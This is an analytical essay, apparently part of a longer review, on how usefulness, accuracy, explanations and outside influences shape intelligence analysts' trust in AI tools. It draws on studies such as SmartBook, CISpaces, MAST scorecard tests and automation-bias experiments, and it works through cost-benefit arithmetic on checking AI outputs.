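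Among people with equal trust in AI-enabled tools, those who rated the tools' usefulness one standard deviation higher had an intention to use them that was 0.39 standard deviations higher on average. The corresponding coefficient for trust was 0.34. The margins of error (0.27 to 0.52 for usefulness, 0.22 to 0.46 for trust) overlap too much to show which matters more. Two analysts who both think the launcher detector would save them a day can still differ in whether they plan to use it, because one of them doubts its flags.

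However, Pham and colleagues defined intention as willingness to rely on the tools in future decisions, which is close to what most people mean by trust, so intention and trust would be related in almost any survey. The participants made routine business decisions, and Pham and colleagues caution against applying the findings to high-stakes or urgent ones.

### What counts as useful in analysis

A tool might be useful to an intelligence analyst because it covers more material, saves her time, fits into her existing work, improves her hypotheses or produces something she can put in a report, though few tools do all of these.

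In their foreword to Hughes and colleagues' study, the heads of GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee expected AI to give analysts quick access to a far greater range of information. This wider coverage can be useful even if it saves no time. For example, a detector that adds two hours to an analyst's day may still be worth having if nobody would otherwise have looked at most of the satellite photographs it scans.

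Speed matters more when the tool does something an analyst would have done herself, such as summarising reports. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit describes language models as exceptionally good at quickly summarising long documents when they can search a document collection first. The unit also asks how anyone can verify that the summaries meet Directive 203, which requires claims to be traced to their sources. A summary without traceable sources may help an analyst decide what to read, but she can't put it in her assessment.

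A tool that works well in a demonstration may fit badly into an analyst's day. In a report covered by UKAuthority, the Turing Institute urged people who introduce machine learning to understand the environments in which analysts work. An analyst who has to copy each flag by hand from one secure system to another may lose all the time the tool saved her.

Better hypotheses are the hardest benefit of an AI tool to measure, and they may slow an analyst down. If the tool's output includes a rival explanation for a series of fuel deliveries, for example, she has more to investigate, even if she wanted to finish early.

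### The cost of checking

Verification cost is the time and effort needed to check an output before using it. Suppose the analyst needs 60 minutes to summarise a batch of reports on the missile unit by hand. With an AI tool, she spends 10 minutes reading its summary and 25 checking it against the reports. In one case out of five, she finds a serious fault and spends another 40 minutes on rework, which adds 8 minutes per summary on average. The second column shows what happens if the reports are harder to check:

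| Average minutes per summary | Quick check | Slow check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 10 |
| Checking | 25 | 45 |
| Rework (one-fifth of 40) | 8 | 8 |
| Total with AI | 43 | 63 |
| Compared with 60 by hand | 17 saved | 3 lost |

The summaries are equally accurate in both columns, but in the second, using the tool takes her more time than it saves. She breaks even when checking takes 42 minutes.

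Faster checks would help this analyst more than better summaries. Starting from the quick check, halving the share of faulty summaries would save her 4 minutes on average, while halving the checking time would save her 12.5. Developers could speed up her checks by linking each sentence to its source passage. Even a tool that never made a mistake would take her 35 minutes per summary if she kept checking everything.

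The average also leaves out the risk of missing a deadline. With the tool, four out of five summaries take her 35 minutes, but one in five takes 75. If the minister's staff need the summary in exactly an hour, she can be sure of finishing on time only if she writes it without the tool. These figures are also correct only if her checks find every fault. She could save more time by skimming, but some of the faults would then reach the minister.

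### SmartBook and the junior colleague

*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that drafts situation reports from the news. SmartBook groups articles into major events and uses a language model to write questions an analyst might ask about each one, such as what motivated an attack. It then finds relevant passages and writes a short answer with links to them. The researchers interviewed ten military personnel with one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports, involved them in the design, and had them try the tool on news about the war in Ukraine.

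Eight of the ten interviewees described trusting AI much as they would trust a person. They wanted dependable information, clear reasoning and facts they could verify, and did not hold AI to a higher standard than a human colleague. Six of the ten were happy to leave most of the drafting to the tool and supervise it as they would review a junior colleague's work. The other four wanted substantial control, from the choice of sources to the report's narrative.

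An AI tool may need to meet a higher standard than a colleague because, if it misreads a certain kind of report, the same mistake can appear in the work of everyone who uses it. A junior analyst's misreading usually affects one assessment, and her supervisor can ask her what she was thinking.

When the analysts tried SmartBook, they checked its sources and claims carefully at first, then less as they got used to it. Eight of the ten agreed that its information was accurate and reliable, and all ten agreed it would help analysts write situation reports. They were a friendly audience, since they had helped design it and had been recruited through the researchers' own networks.

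The lighter checking of SmartBook was probably unwarranted. In an automatic test, the passages SmartBook cited fully supported only about 69 per cent of its sentences. The test can make mistakes, and an unsupported sentence is not necessarily false. But one summary printed in the paper identifies a 15-year-old girl killed in a missile strike on Dnipro as Kyrylo Tymoshenko, who was a male official in the Ukrainian president's office. An analyst who did not know the name could easily have missed the error.

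Gangi Reddy and colleagues also asked an expert analyst with ten years' experience to edit 94 of the summaries until they met professional standards. The expert left 15 per cent of them unchanged. In the others, the most common fault was missing information, and the expert inserted more than twenty times as much text as they deleted. The researchers take this as a sign that SmartBook provides a good first draft that may not need extensive revision.

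The figures can also be read less favourably. Deleting a bad sentence is quick, but adding missing information means already knowing it or finding it out, which is much of the work of writing a report. The paper doesn't report how long the editing took, so it can't show that SmartBook saved any time. SmartBook's language models are also several generations old, and current ones would probably leave out less.

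### A tool for structured reasoning

Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022), in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, evaluated CISpaces, a tool that helps analysts reason instead of drafting text for them. An analyst lays out evidence and claims as boxes on a screen and links the ones that support or contradict each other. The software then works out which claims can be accepted together. In one example, a pumping station has exploded and people have fallen ill. One of three hypotheses depends on a claim that emergency services may be using the local water supply, but the tool's record of sources shows that the report behind this claim is a year old. Without the claim, only two hypotheses are left.

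Six expert analysts from Britain and the United States watched a ten-minute video of CISpaces and answered 17 open questions and 35 multiple-choice questions based on the technology acceptance model. They mostly agreed that CISpaces was useful, relevant to their work and likely to improve their analysis. They liked being able to see rival hypotheses side by side and to show colleagues how they had reached a conclusion.

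The analysts' main worry about CISpaces was the time it would take. One expected that building the diagrams would make the work take ten times as long, and said that "time is the one thing that analysts don't have". They doubted that CISpaces would be compatible with their other systems, and all six wanted it to generate reports automatically. Several thought it would suit long-term or complex analysis better than urgent work, or would be good for training.

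None of the six had used the tool, so these are predictions, and the tenfold estimate is a guess. Toniolo and colleagues also used the answers to estimate how each factor in the acceptance model affected the others, but six people are far too few for this. Their results suggested that ease of use made the tool seem less useful, which contradicts the usual finding, and the researchers attribute such results to the small sample. The analysts' comments are more informative. The analyst spends time building the diagram, but the benefits go largely to other people, such as the reviewer who can follow the argument and the colleague who takes over the case, so a manager might find CISpaces more useful than the analyst does.

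### Which work to delegate

Martin's essay on delegation can help analysts think about which tasks they should hand over. In his account, decision-makers delegate sensing because they can't do it in person. For example, a policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner can't inspect an enemy's missiles. Decision-makers delegate sense-making because they can't process the information themselves.

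An analyst who uses an AI tool is therefore delegating work that someone has already delegated to her. Martin's argument from capacity supports handing over a search through 10,000 images, because she can't do it herself. It gives less support for handing over the judgement about whether the launchers will move, because the minister asked for hers. The search is also easier to check, which is another reason to delegate it rather than the judgement. She can check a flagged launcher by looking at the photograph, but she would have to redo most of the analysis to check a judgement about a president's intentions.

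The boundary between collection and sense-making is not always clear. Selecting 20 reports out of several hundred helps with collection, but it also involves a judgment about what matters. Language models can also be useful for sense-making if the analyst treats their output as suggestions. For example, she could list her own explanations for the fuel deliveries and then ask a model what she has missed. Pfaff warns that generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong, and that analysts may give them too much weight because they sound authoritative. Ruling out bad hypotheses takes time, so a long list could leave the analyst worse off than a short one.

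### Does usefulness lead to trust?

People who find a tool useful also tend to trust it. In the survey by Pham and colleagues, the estimated correlation between perceived usefulness and trust was 0.67 after allowing for measurement error. This correlation has at least three possible explanations.

Usefulness could lead to trust, because an analyst who finds a tool helpful uses it more often and, if it works well, sees more correct outputs. The SmartBook analysts' trust grew in roughly this way as they used it. But they were also checking its sources, so what they learned about its accuracy may have mattered more than how helpful they found it.

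Trust could also make a tool more useful. In the summary example, the analyst saves 17 minutes if she checks everything. If she trusted the summaries enough to use them unchecked, she would save 50 minutes. If she trusted them so little that she also did the whole task by hand, she would lose 10. She would rate the same tool's usefulness very differently in each case. This is a strong reason to expect trust to have some effect on perceived usefulness, at least for tools whose main benefit is speed.

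Finally, the survey may not separate perceived usefulness from trust. If each person's general opinion of AI correlated at 0.82 with both their answers about usefulness and their answers about trust, the two sets of answers would correlate at 0.67 (0.82² ≈ 0.67) even if neither belief affected the other. Pham and colleagues tested for this kind of bias and found that no single factor explained most of the variation in people's answers, but that test would detect only an extreme case. The definitions also overlap, because trust in Lee and See's sense includes the expectation that a tool will help, which is close to calling it useful.

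Usefulness and trust don't always go together. The signals collector who used a poor classifier only for leads found it useful without trusting its labels. An analyst might also fully trust a detector for a type of launcher but have no use for it because the neighbouring army doesn't own any. Usefulness and trust probably reinforce each other, but a survey that asks everyone only once can't show how much each affects the other. Researchers could find out more by giving two groups the same tool, with the same accuracy, but giving one group ten times as much material to get through. If that group came to trust the tool more, its greater usefulness to them would be the likely cause.

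### Heavy use without trust

The technology acceptance model works best when people can choose whether to use a system. When a manager requires a tool, an analyst's intention to use it is weak evidence of what she thinks of it. Pham and colleagues suggest that adoption and trust may diverge when an organisation rewards people for using a system whether or not they rely on its output. For example, if managers counted how often she used the summariser, she might write her summary by hand and then run the tool to satisfy them. The records would show a successful adoption, although she would have spent more than an hour on the task.

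Analysts can face strong pressure to adopt AI without a formal order. The CIA director's refusal to wait for a risk-free approach puts pressure on the agency but doesn't instruct any individual analyst to use AI. Still, an analyst may have little choice once a tool is built into her software. If one of the agency's planned AI "coworkers" selects the reports that appear at the top of her screen, she relies on it every morning, whatever she thinks of it.

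Deadlines can have the same effect. If the analyst has only 20 minutes to summarise the reports, she can't do it by hand, and reading the AI summary leaves her 10 minutes for a check that takes 25. She may use the summary anyway, though she trusts it no more than she did the day before. Her readers may add to the pressure. The two members of Canadian government boards who tried SmartBook thought seeing the sources was important, but less important than getting information on time and in the right format.

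In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms which reward speed and easily readable products can gradually make it harder for analysts to reach a deeper understanding or hold back from a conclusion. Because this rarely causes an immediate error, managers could see faster reports for months before noticing a problem.

An analyst who has to use a summariser she distrusts may check it more carefully than a colleague who chose it, and so catch more of its mistakes. But she is much worse off if her managers plan her workload as if checking took no time.

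## How do accuracy, explanation and usefulness work together?

One signals intelligence collector told Dorton and Harper that he trusted a tool to flag possible finds but not to classify them. He understood its weaknesses, so he used its flags to decide where to look and then classified the finds himself. He was happy with this because the tool gave him "good enough advice as a tipper" about things a person could have missed. If a survey had asked how much he trusted the tool, he would have had to combine two different answers into one.

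### When is an inaccurate tool worth using?

Whether an unchecked output is worth using depends on the chance that it is right (p), the benefit if it is right (B) and the cost if it is wrong (C). On average, each output gains the user pB and loses (1 − p)C. The gain is larger than the loss when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose 30 in every 100 of the collector's flags are right, a precision of 30 per cent. If he treats them as tips, each right one saves him 200 minutes of searching and each wrong one wastes 10 minutes. The tool's precision is well above the threshold for saving him time, which is 10/210, or about 5 per cent. A hundred tips save him a net 5,300 minutes.

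Suppose the analyst instead copies the tool's labels straight into a report, where a wrong label does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. The tool must now be right more than 90 per cent of the time to do more good than harm, and it falls well short of that. Its error rate is the same as before, but a wrong label in a report may never be checked, while the analyst would catch a wrong tip on looking at the signal.

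These figures are invented, and few collectors could put numbers on B and C. This collector would not need exact numbers, because his tool is far above one threshold and far below the other. An error can do so much harm that hardly any tool would pass. In the Iraq war, the Patriot missile system identified allied jets as enemy aircraft. Its operators approved the attack it recommended, killing American and British pilots (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*).

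The formula covers only outputs that people use without checking. If the collector instead checked every label before reporting it, whether the tool was worth having would depend on how much time and effort the checking took.

### What a good explanation adds

Suppose the tool now explains its labels, which helps the collector keep 90 per cent of the right ones and reject 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 labels, he keeps 27 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. About 66 per cent of the labels he keeps are right (27 out of 41), up from 30 per cent but still too few for the report. To reach 90 per cent without losing any more right labels, he would have to reject 67 of the 70 wrong ones.

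The same explanations would do more for a better tool. In this table, each right label he reports is worth 1, each wrong one costs 9, and a rejected label counts as 0:

| Right labels (of 100) | Value without explanations | Value with explanations | Right among those kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −600 | −99 | 66 |
| 80 | −100 | +36 | 95 |
| 99 | +90 | +87 | 99.8 |

The effects of accuracy and explanation don't simply add up, because explanations don't help equally in every row. They reduce the damage most for the least accurate tool, but that tool still isn't fit for the report. They make the 80 per cent tool usable, which neither its accuracy nor the explanations could do alone. They do slight harm with the 99 per cent tool, because the collector throws out about ten correct labels to avoid less than one wrong one.

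The explanations would also do slight harm if the analyst only wanted leads from the original tool. He would lose three good tips, worth 600 minutes, and save 560 minutes by avoiding 56 bad ones, before counting the time he spent reading the explanations.

Explanations probably don't help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones as well as this assumes, since their average effect in experiments has been small. The real collector's understanding helped him in another way. He knew the tool's general weaknesses, so he could choose a use in which its mistakes did little harm.

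### Varying accuracy and explanations together

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy and explanation in one experiment. They divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, one with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. The researchers measured how many anomalies people diagnosed correctly and how long they took.

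People performed better with explanations and reported more trust, more confidence and a better grasp of the situation. The agent's accuracy affected their performance, confidence and mental workload but had no significant effect on their trust, which, at face value, depended on the explanations alone.

However, the design made an effect of explanations much easier to detect than an effect of accuracy. All 30 people worked both with and without explanations, so the researchers could compare each person's trust in the two conditions. This comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change of about half a standard deviation. The researchers tested each accuracy level on a separate group of about ten people, so the difference between two groups would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. The experiment could therefore have missed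 a sizeable effect of accuracy on trust, and larger reviews have found that accuracy does affect trust.

In a follow-up study, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an agent called Daphne. Daphne described how likely each diagnosis was in words in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in the other. People did worse on faults that lacked a fairly clear diagnosis, but the detailed explanations improved their performance most on those faults.

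This is direct evidence that the value of an explanation depends on the case. A person who sees one obvious diagnosis has little use for a justification. But the fuller explanations differed from the basic ones in both their numbers and their reasons, so the numbers may have helped more than the reasons did. An uncertain diagnosis also doesn't mean the tool is inaccurate, since a good tool will give an uncertain diagnosis when the evidence is ambiguous.

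### When the advice is wrong

Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. They varied whether the advice was correct, how confident the AI was, and whether its explanation was local, meaning about the X-ray at hand, or global, meaning about how the AI worked more generally. The trade site DOTmed reported these results:

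| AI advice | Accuracy with local explanations (%) | Accuracy with global explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Incorrect | 23.6 | 26.1 |

Diagnostic accuracy was about 60 to 70 percentage points higher when the AI's advice was correct than when it was wrong, a far larger difference than the type of explanation made. Local explanations improved accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and reduced it by 2.5 when it was wrong. By the threshold formula, they lead to more correct diagnoses overall if the AI is right more than 25 per cent of the time (2.5 out of 10). If each extra mistake caused by wrong advice did nine times as much harm as an extra correct diagnosis did good, the AI would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time for local explanations to be worthwhile. These thresholds are only rough, because the 2.5-point difference is small and may be due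 to chance, but they show why a developer needs to know a tool's accuracy and the harm its errors cause before choosing the best explanation.

The same calculation gives a less favourable result for people with no medical training. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which they diagnosed skin diseases with several kinds of AI support. Explanations from a language model improved their accuracy by 13.4 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by 21.1 per cent when it was wrong, according to Digital Health Insights. If both changes use the same measure and baseline, the AI would have to be right more than 61 per cent of the time for its explanations to help overall. The threshold also depends on the user's expertise, since wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians in the study.

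### Excusing a tool's mistakes

An older set of experiments shows that explanations can raise trust in a poor tool. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), university students viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions.

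When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. The explanation kept students from abandoning a good aid, but it also led students with a bad aid to keep using it.

The collector also knew why his tool made mistakes, and he became more selective. Knowing the reason for errors should help people judge individual outputs only if they can tell when that reason applies. If an analyst learns that shadows sometimes cause her launcher detector to make mistakes, she can check for shadows around each flagged vehicle and give less weight to the flags where she finds them. If she learns only that the detector "may be affected by image conditions", that explanation would make its past errors seem reasonable without helping her spot new ones.

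These experiments are more than 20 years old and the participants were not analysts, but the problem remains. For example, an analyst who is warned that a language model sometimes invents facts still does not know which sentence to check.

### A scorecard based on the analytic standards

In 2019, a team from government and industry turned the nine US tradecraft standards into a checklist for AI tools, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). It rates properties such as sourcing, uncertainty, alternatives, logic and accuracy on four levels from poor to excellent. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) introduces MAST by asking what would increase an analyst's trust in a system's outputs, which is different from asking what would make the outputs deserve that trust.

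To test the scorecard, Salehi and colleagues built two versions of each of two tools. The fuller versions had features designed to score well, while the basic ones had only what the task required. Both versions of each tool used the same algorithms.

Facewise compares the photograph on an identity document with one supposedly taken at an airport. A fuller version also shows the algorithm's confidence, checks whether the document has expired and gives further details. The researchers tested both versions on 146 US airport security officers, half using each, who judged 80 pairs of faces.

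In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 23 Homeland Security analysts used a news-summary tool called READIT. They had about an hour to search news from a fictional city and write a 250-word report on the plot they found. The researchers had planted false leads among the articles and scored each report from 1 to 5 on how well it avoided them.

| Measure | Facewise, fuller | Facewise, basic | p | READIT, fuller | READIT, basic | p |
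|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | < 0.001 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| General trust (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.37 | 3.01 | 0.031 | 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.303 |
| Perceived risk | 2.67 | 3.10 | 0.021 | 2.55 | 3.33 | 0.05 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 0.097 | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 | 0.505 |

Participants trusted the systems with better scorecards more, though not on every measure, and did not make clearly better decisions with them. On a second trust questionnaire, the two Facewise groups did not differ significantly, and analysts trusted the fuller version of READIT significantly more only on the "purpose" items. These items ask whether a tool can help people with their tasks even when it makes errors, which is close to perceived utility. The extra information may therefore have persuaded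 the analysts that READIT was useful more than that it was reliable.

The Facewise result on performance is more informative than the READIT result. Based on the Facewise figures, an improvement of more than about five percentage points is unlikely. In READIT, the fuller version could have made reports two points worse or one point better, so the figures provide very little evidence about its effect on analysts' work.

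The fuller versions also took longer to use. Facewise officers spent two extra seconds on each pair, or 160 seconds over the set. If their two-point gain in accuracy was real, it amounted to between one and two more correct decisions. Cohen and colleagues report that analysts with the fuller READIT took about ten minutes longer on average, though the timing data in Salehi and colleagues' paper show no significant difference.

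### More information, same accuracy

Facewise may not have deserved the extra trust. Its algorithm was right 95 per cent of the time in the developers' tests but only about 56 per cent of the time on difficult faces, which made up at least half of the 80 pairs. Its overall accuracy on the 80 pairs was so probably no better than about 75 per cent, roughly what the officers achieved with its help. The researchers warned the officers that the algorithm could be wrong but did not say how often. They also did not measure whether anyone's trust matched the algorithm's reliability.

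People even rated the fuller versions higher for accuracy. Analysts gave the fuller version of READIT 3.18 out of 4 and the basic version 1.92, and officers' ratings of the two Facewise versions also differed significantly. The wording may be part of the reason, because each scorecard question came with a description of the relevant features, and people may have rated those features instead of the outputs. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' study of meal advice, people thought the AI was more reliable after seeing visual explanations, though their trust in it did not rise significantly.

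Trust in a tool can rise before anyone has used it. Cohen and colleagues showed 43 online participants a video of either a fuller or a basic version of an earlier READIT design. Trust was significantly higher among the 17 who saw the fuller version than among the 26 who saw the basic one, although nobody in either group had tried the tool.

Some of the extra features may also have confused people. In pilot tests of READIT, non-experts thought the largest bubbles on a chart of topics were the most important, but size only showed how often a topic came up. This could mislead people searching for an unusual plot. The researchers explained the chart in a training video but did not test whether the analysts had understood it.

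### Do the three factors add up?

Explanations can partly replace accuracy as a source of trust. The students trusted unreliable aids once they had heard a reason for the aids' errors, and the airport officers trusted Facewise more when it gave them more information. Explanations are a much poorer replacement for accuracy in making decisions, because a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

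People may also use explanations as a substitute for checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who felt more willing to rely on an AI used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the underlying evidence tended to be less willing to rely on it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust seems to have led this person to the evidence, but for others the evidence may have caused the distrust. An analyst who reads only the explanation will miss any error it repeats.

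An accurate AI system helps only if people use its answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly by themselves and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answers. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so people who accepted every answer would probably have done much better. Accepting every answer would have been a reasonable policy if all errors were equally serious, but a bad one if a few of them could lead to war.

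Usefulness is the hardest factor to separate from the others. None of these experiments varied the benefit of a correct output or the harm from a wrong one. Salehi and colleagues measured perceived benefit, but people's ratings of trust, benefit, risk and credibility were so closely related that the researchers could not estimate how each one separately related to the scorecard. They combined the ratings instead and found that scorecard results mostly tracked how favorably people viewed the tool overall.

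The evidence suggests that the effects of accuracy, explanation and usefulness depend on one another rather than simply adding up, at least for decisions. How much there is to gain or lose in a task determines how accurate a tool must be, and an explanation helps most when it brings a tool that falls just short up to that level. The three factors therefore have no fixed order of importance. The collector would have welcomed more accuracy in his leads but could manage without it. If his commander started treating those leads as confirmed findings, the required accuracy would rise from 5 to 90 per cent, even though the tool had not changed.

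## Which influences on trust lie outside the tool?

Two analysts can use the same launcher detector on the same photographs and trust it to different degrees, for reasons that a test of the detector would not reveal. One may trust it less because she knows that inexperienced people labelled its training images, because she is more confident in her own reading of the photographs, or because her manager will blame her for a false alarm.

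### What other people do with the tool

Dorton went back to the 30 incidents from the main interview study to see how other people's dealings with a tool had affected each participant's trust in it. Most research treats trust as a relationship between one user and one machine, so he called these wider influences "supradyadic", meaning that they go beyond the pair. Leaving aside simple endorsements and reputation, he counted 27 of them, 17 before the participant used the tool, 7 during use and 3 afterwards:

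| Stage | What affected trust | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether users took part in development | 10 |
| Before use | How other people labelled or supplied the data | 7 |
| During use | Whether other people confirmed an output | 4 |
| During use | Colleagues could no longer spot the tool's errors | 2 |
| During use | Someone was on hand to fix problems | 1 |
| After use | How colleagues used or misused the outputs | 2 |
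| After use | Users had no way to send feedback to developers | 1 |

Participants trusted tools more when users or subject experts had helped design them. One said a tool's developers "knew the math behind it" but could not translate it for the users. Another distrusted a tool because the analysts who labelled its training data had to give a definite answer every time, and could not record their confidence or say "I don't know". Under that rule, a labeller who can't tell whether a blurred shape is a launcher has to guess, and the model is trained on the guess as if it were certain.

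Colleagues' use of an output could also damage trust. One participant's team needed a month or more to work out a figure that an AI tool had already supplied. By then other people had "latched on to the AI output", and the team had to ask them to tell their bosses they were wrong.

Dorton doubts whether all of this is about other people. He concedes that the seven cases about data may simply be performance problems, which would leave only 20 interactions. He also suggests that some of the interactions may concern a tool's fitness for the work more than trust. The same doubt could extend to the four cases of confirmation, since a second source that agrees with a tool is evidence of its accuracy. It could also extend to the ten cases about development, since users who help design a tool probably make it more useful.

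Even so, an analyst rarely knows a tool's error rate. What she knows about the people who built it may be the best evidence she has, and it is reasonable for her to use it. The counts are a weak guide to how common each influence is, because Dorton sorted the accounts into themes himself and one incident could supply several interactions. The participant whose team spent a month on its figure was also the one who complained about the developers' maths.

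### What the user brings

The largest experiment on differences between users, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It had no analyst sample. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

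Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least knowledge of AI, and the least familiarity and experience with it, changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They also report that people with a more favourable view of AI were more likely to follow its advice, though the relationship was not linear.

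Self-confidence mattered too. The researchers told participants how they had done in five practice rounds. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right.

The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so changing an answer could correct an error or introduce one. A low rate of change therefore does not show that trust is well calibrated. Better evidence comes from people who did badly in practice. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that corrected an error, instead of introducing one, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70.

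Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there are few people at the top of the knowledge scale. Most participants also had little reason to be confident in their own skill, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice and guessing would have given them 2.5. An imagery analyst with ten years' experience of military vehicles has much better grounds for rejecting a tool's advice.

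In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. Again, none of the participants took part as analysts. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice:

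| Share of rounds (%) | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4 | 45.1 |

These are shares of all the rounds in the comparison. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets would follow the advice 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent. The cadets were therefore less prone to overreliance (following wrong advice) but no less prone to underreliance (rejecting good advice).

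Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right compared with 52 per cent for the public. They took part three years after the public, when more people had used AI.

### Professionals who discount all advice

Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) included participants whose work was closer to intelligence. It compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. The researchers recruited the professionals through national security email lists and do not identify any of them as intelligence analysts.

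Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, for example whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. Some people read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the numbers were the same. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

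weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an analyst puts the chance of a launcher move at 40 per cent, receives advice of 80 and settles on 50, she has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, giving the advice a weight of 25 per cent. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, the public gave more weight to advice from the "algorithm" than to the same advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30 per cent or so that is usual in such research. Their reluctance therefore reflects confidence in their own judgement more than distrust of algorithms.

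Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate than the public, but this is less certain because it depends on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was poor. That advice gave a 12 per cent chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). Their figures imply that the advice averaged 0.68 across the three events, while someone who answered "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.50. The experiment is stronger evidence that the professionals held on to their own views than that they were wrong to do so.

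If serving analysts behave the same way, a more accurate tool might do little to change how much they rely on it. A manager who saw an analyst reject the tool's output could easily blame the tool, even though the analyst would have been just as likely to reject a colleague's advice.

### When someone vouches for a tool

In the naval interviews, a colleague's endorsement created some trust. Such an endorsement is useful evidence if the colleague has tested the tool on similar work. But if five people in an office recommend a translation tool because the head of desk likes it, their opinions add little to hers. Colleagues can also wrongly reject a tool's output. Analysts elsewhere told one of Dorton's participants that an AI output must be inaccurate, but the output turned out to be right.

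The aircraft experiments also tested a more formal kind of endorsement. Some participants read that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as tested. Among the 9,000 adults in Horowitz and Kahn's study, that description increased how often people changed their answers after AI advice by less than two percentage points, and it made little difference to people whose general trust in AI was below average.

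Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers chose at random which advice would be wrong. The cadets could not have known that, and a sentence about testing was enough to make them rely more on an adviser that was no better than the untested one.

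Formal accreditation could also lead an analyst to trust a tool, but it gives her good reason to do so only if the tests covered work like hers. A launcher detector that passed tests in the desert might deserve little trust in forest. Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems. Several senior officials in their study wanted a formal scheme. Other participants asked how a model made for one narrow purpose could gain credibility when it might have no record of dependable results.

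*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on oversight as well as on technical and operational considerations. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical options that differ in several ways at once, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Because the officers judged imagined systems, the results show what they thought would earn their trust, which may differ from what earns it in daily use.

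It is also unclear who could independently assure analysts that a tool works. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test and evaluate AI systems. Analysts may therefore have to rely on the vendor's own tests.

### The officials who read the assessment

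An analyst also has to consider whether her readers will accept a tool's contribution. Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts. To study the readers directly, they then gave 16 senior UK officials a fictional scenario about election security, with invented outputs from a plausible AI classifier.

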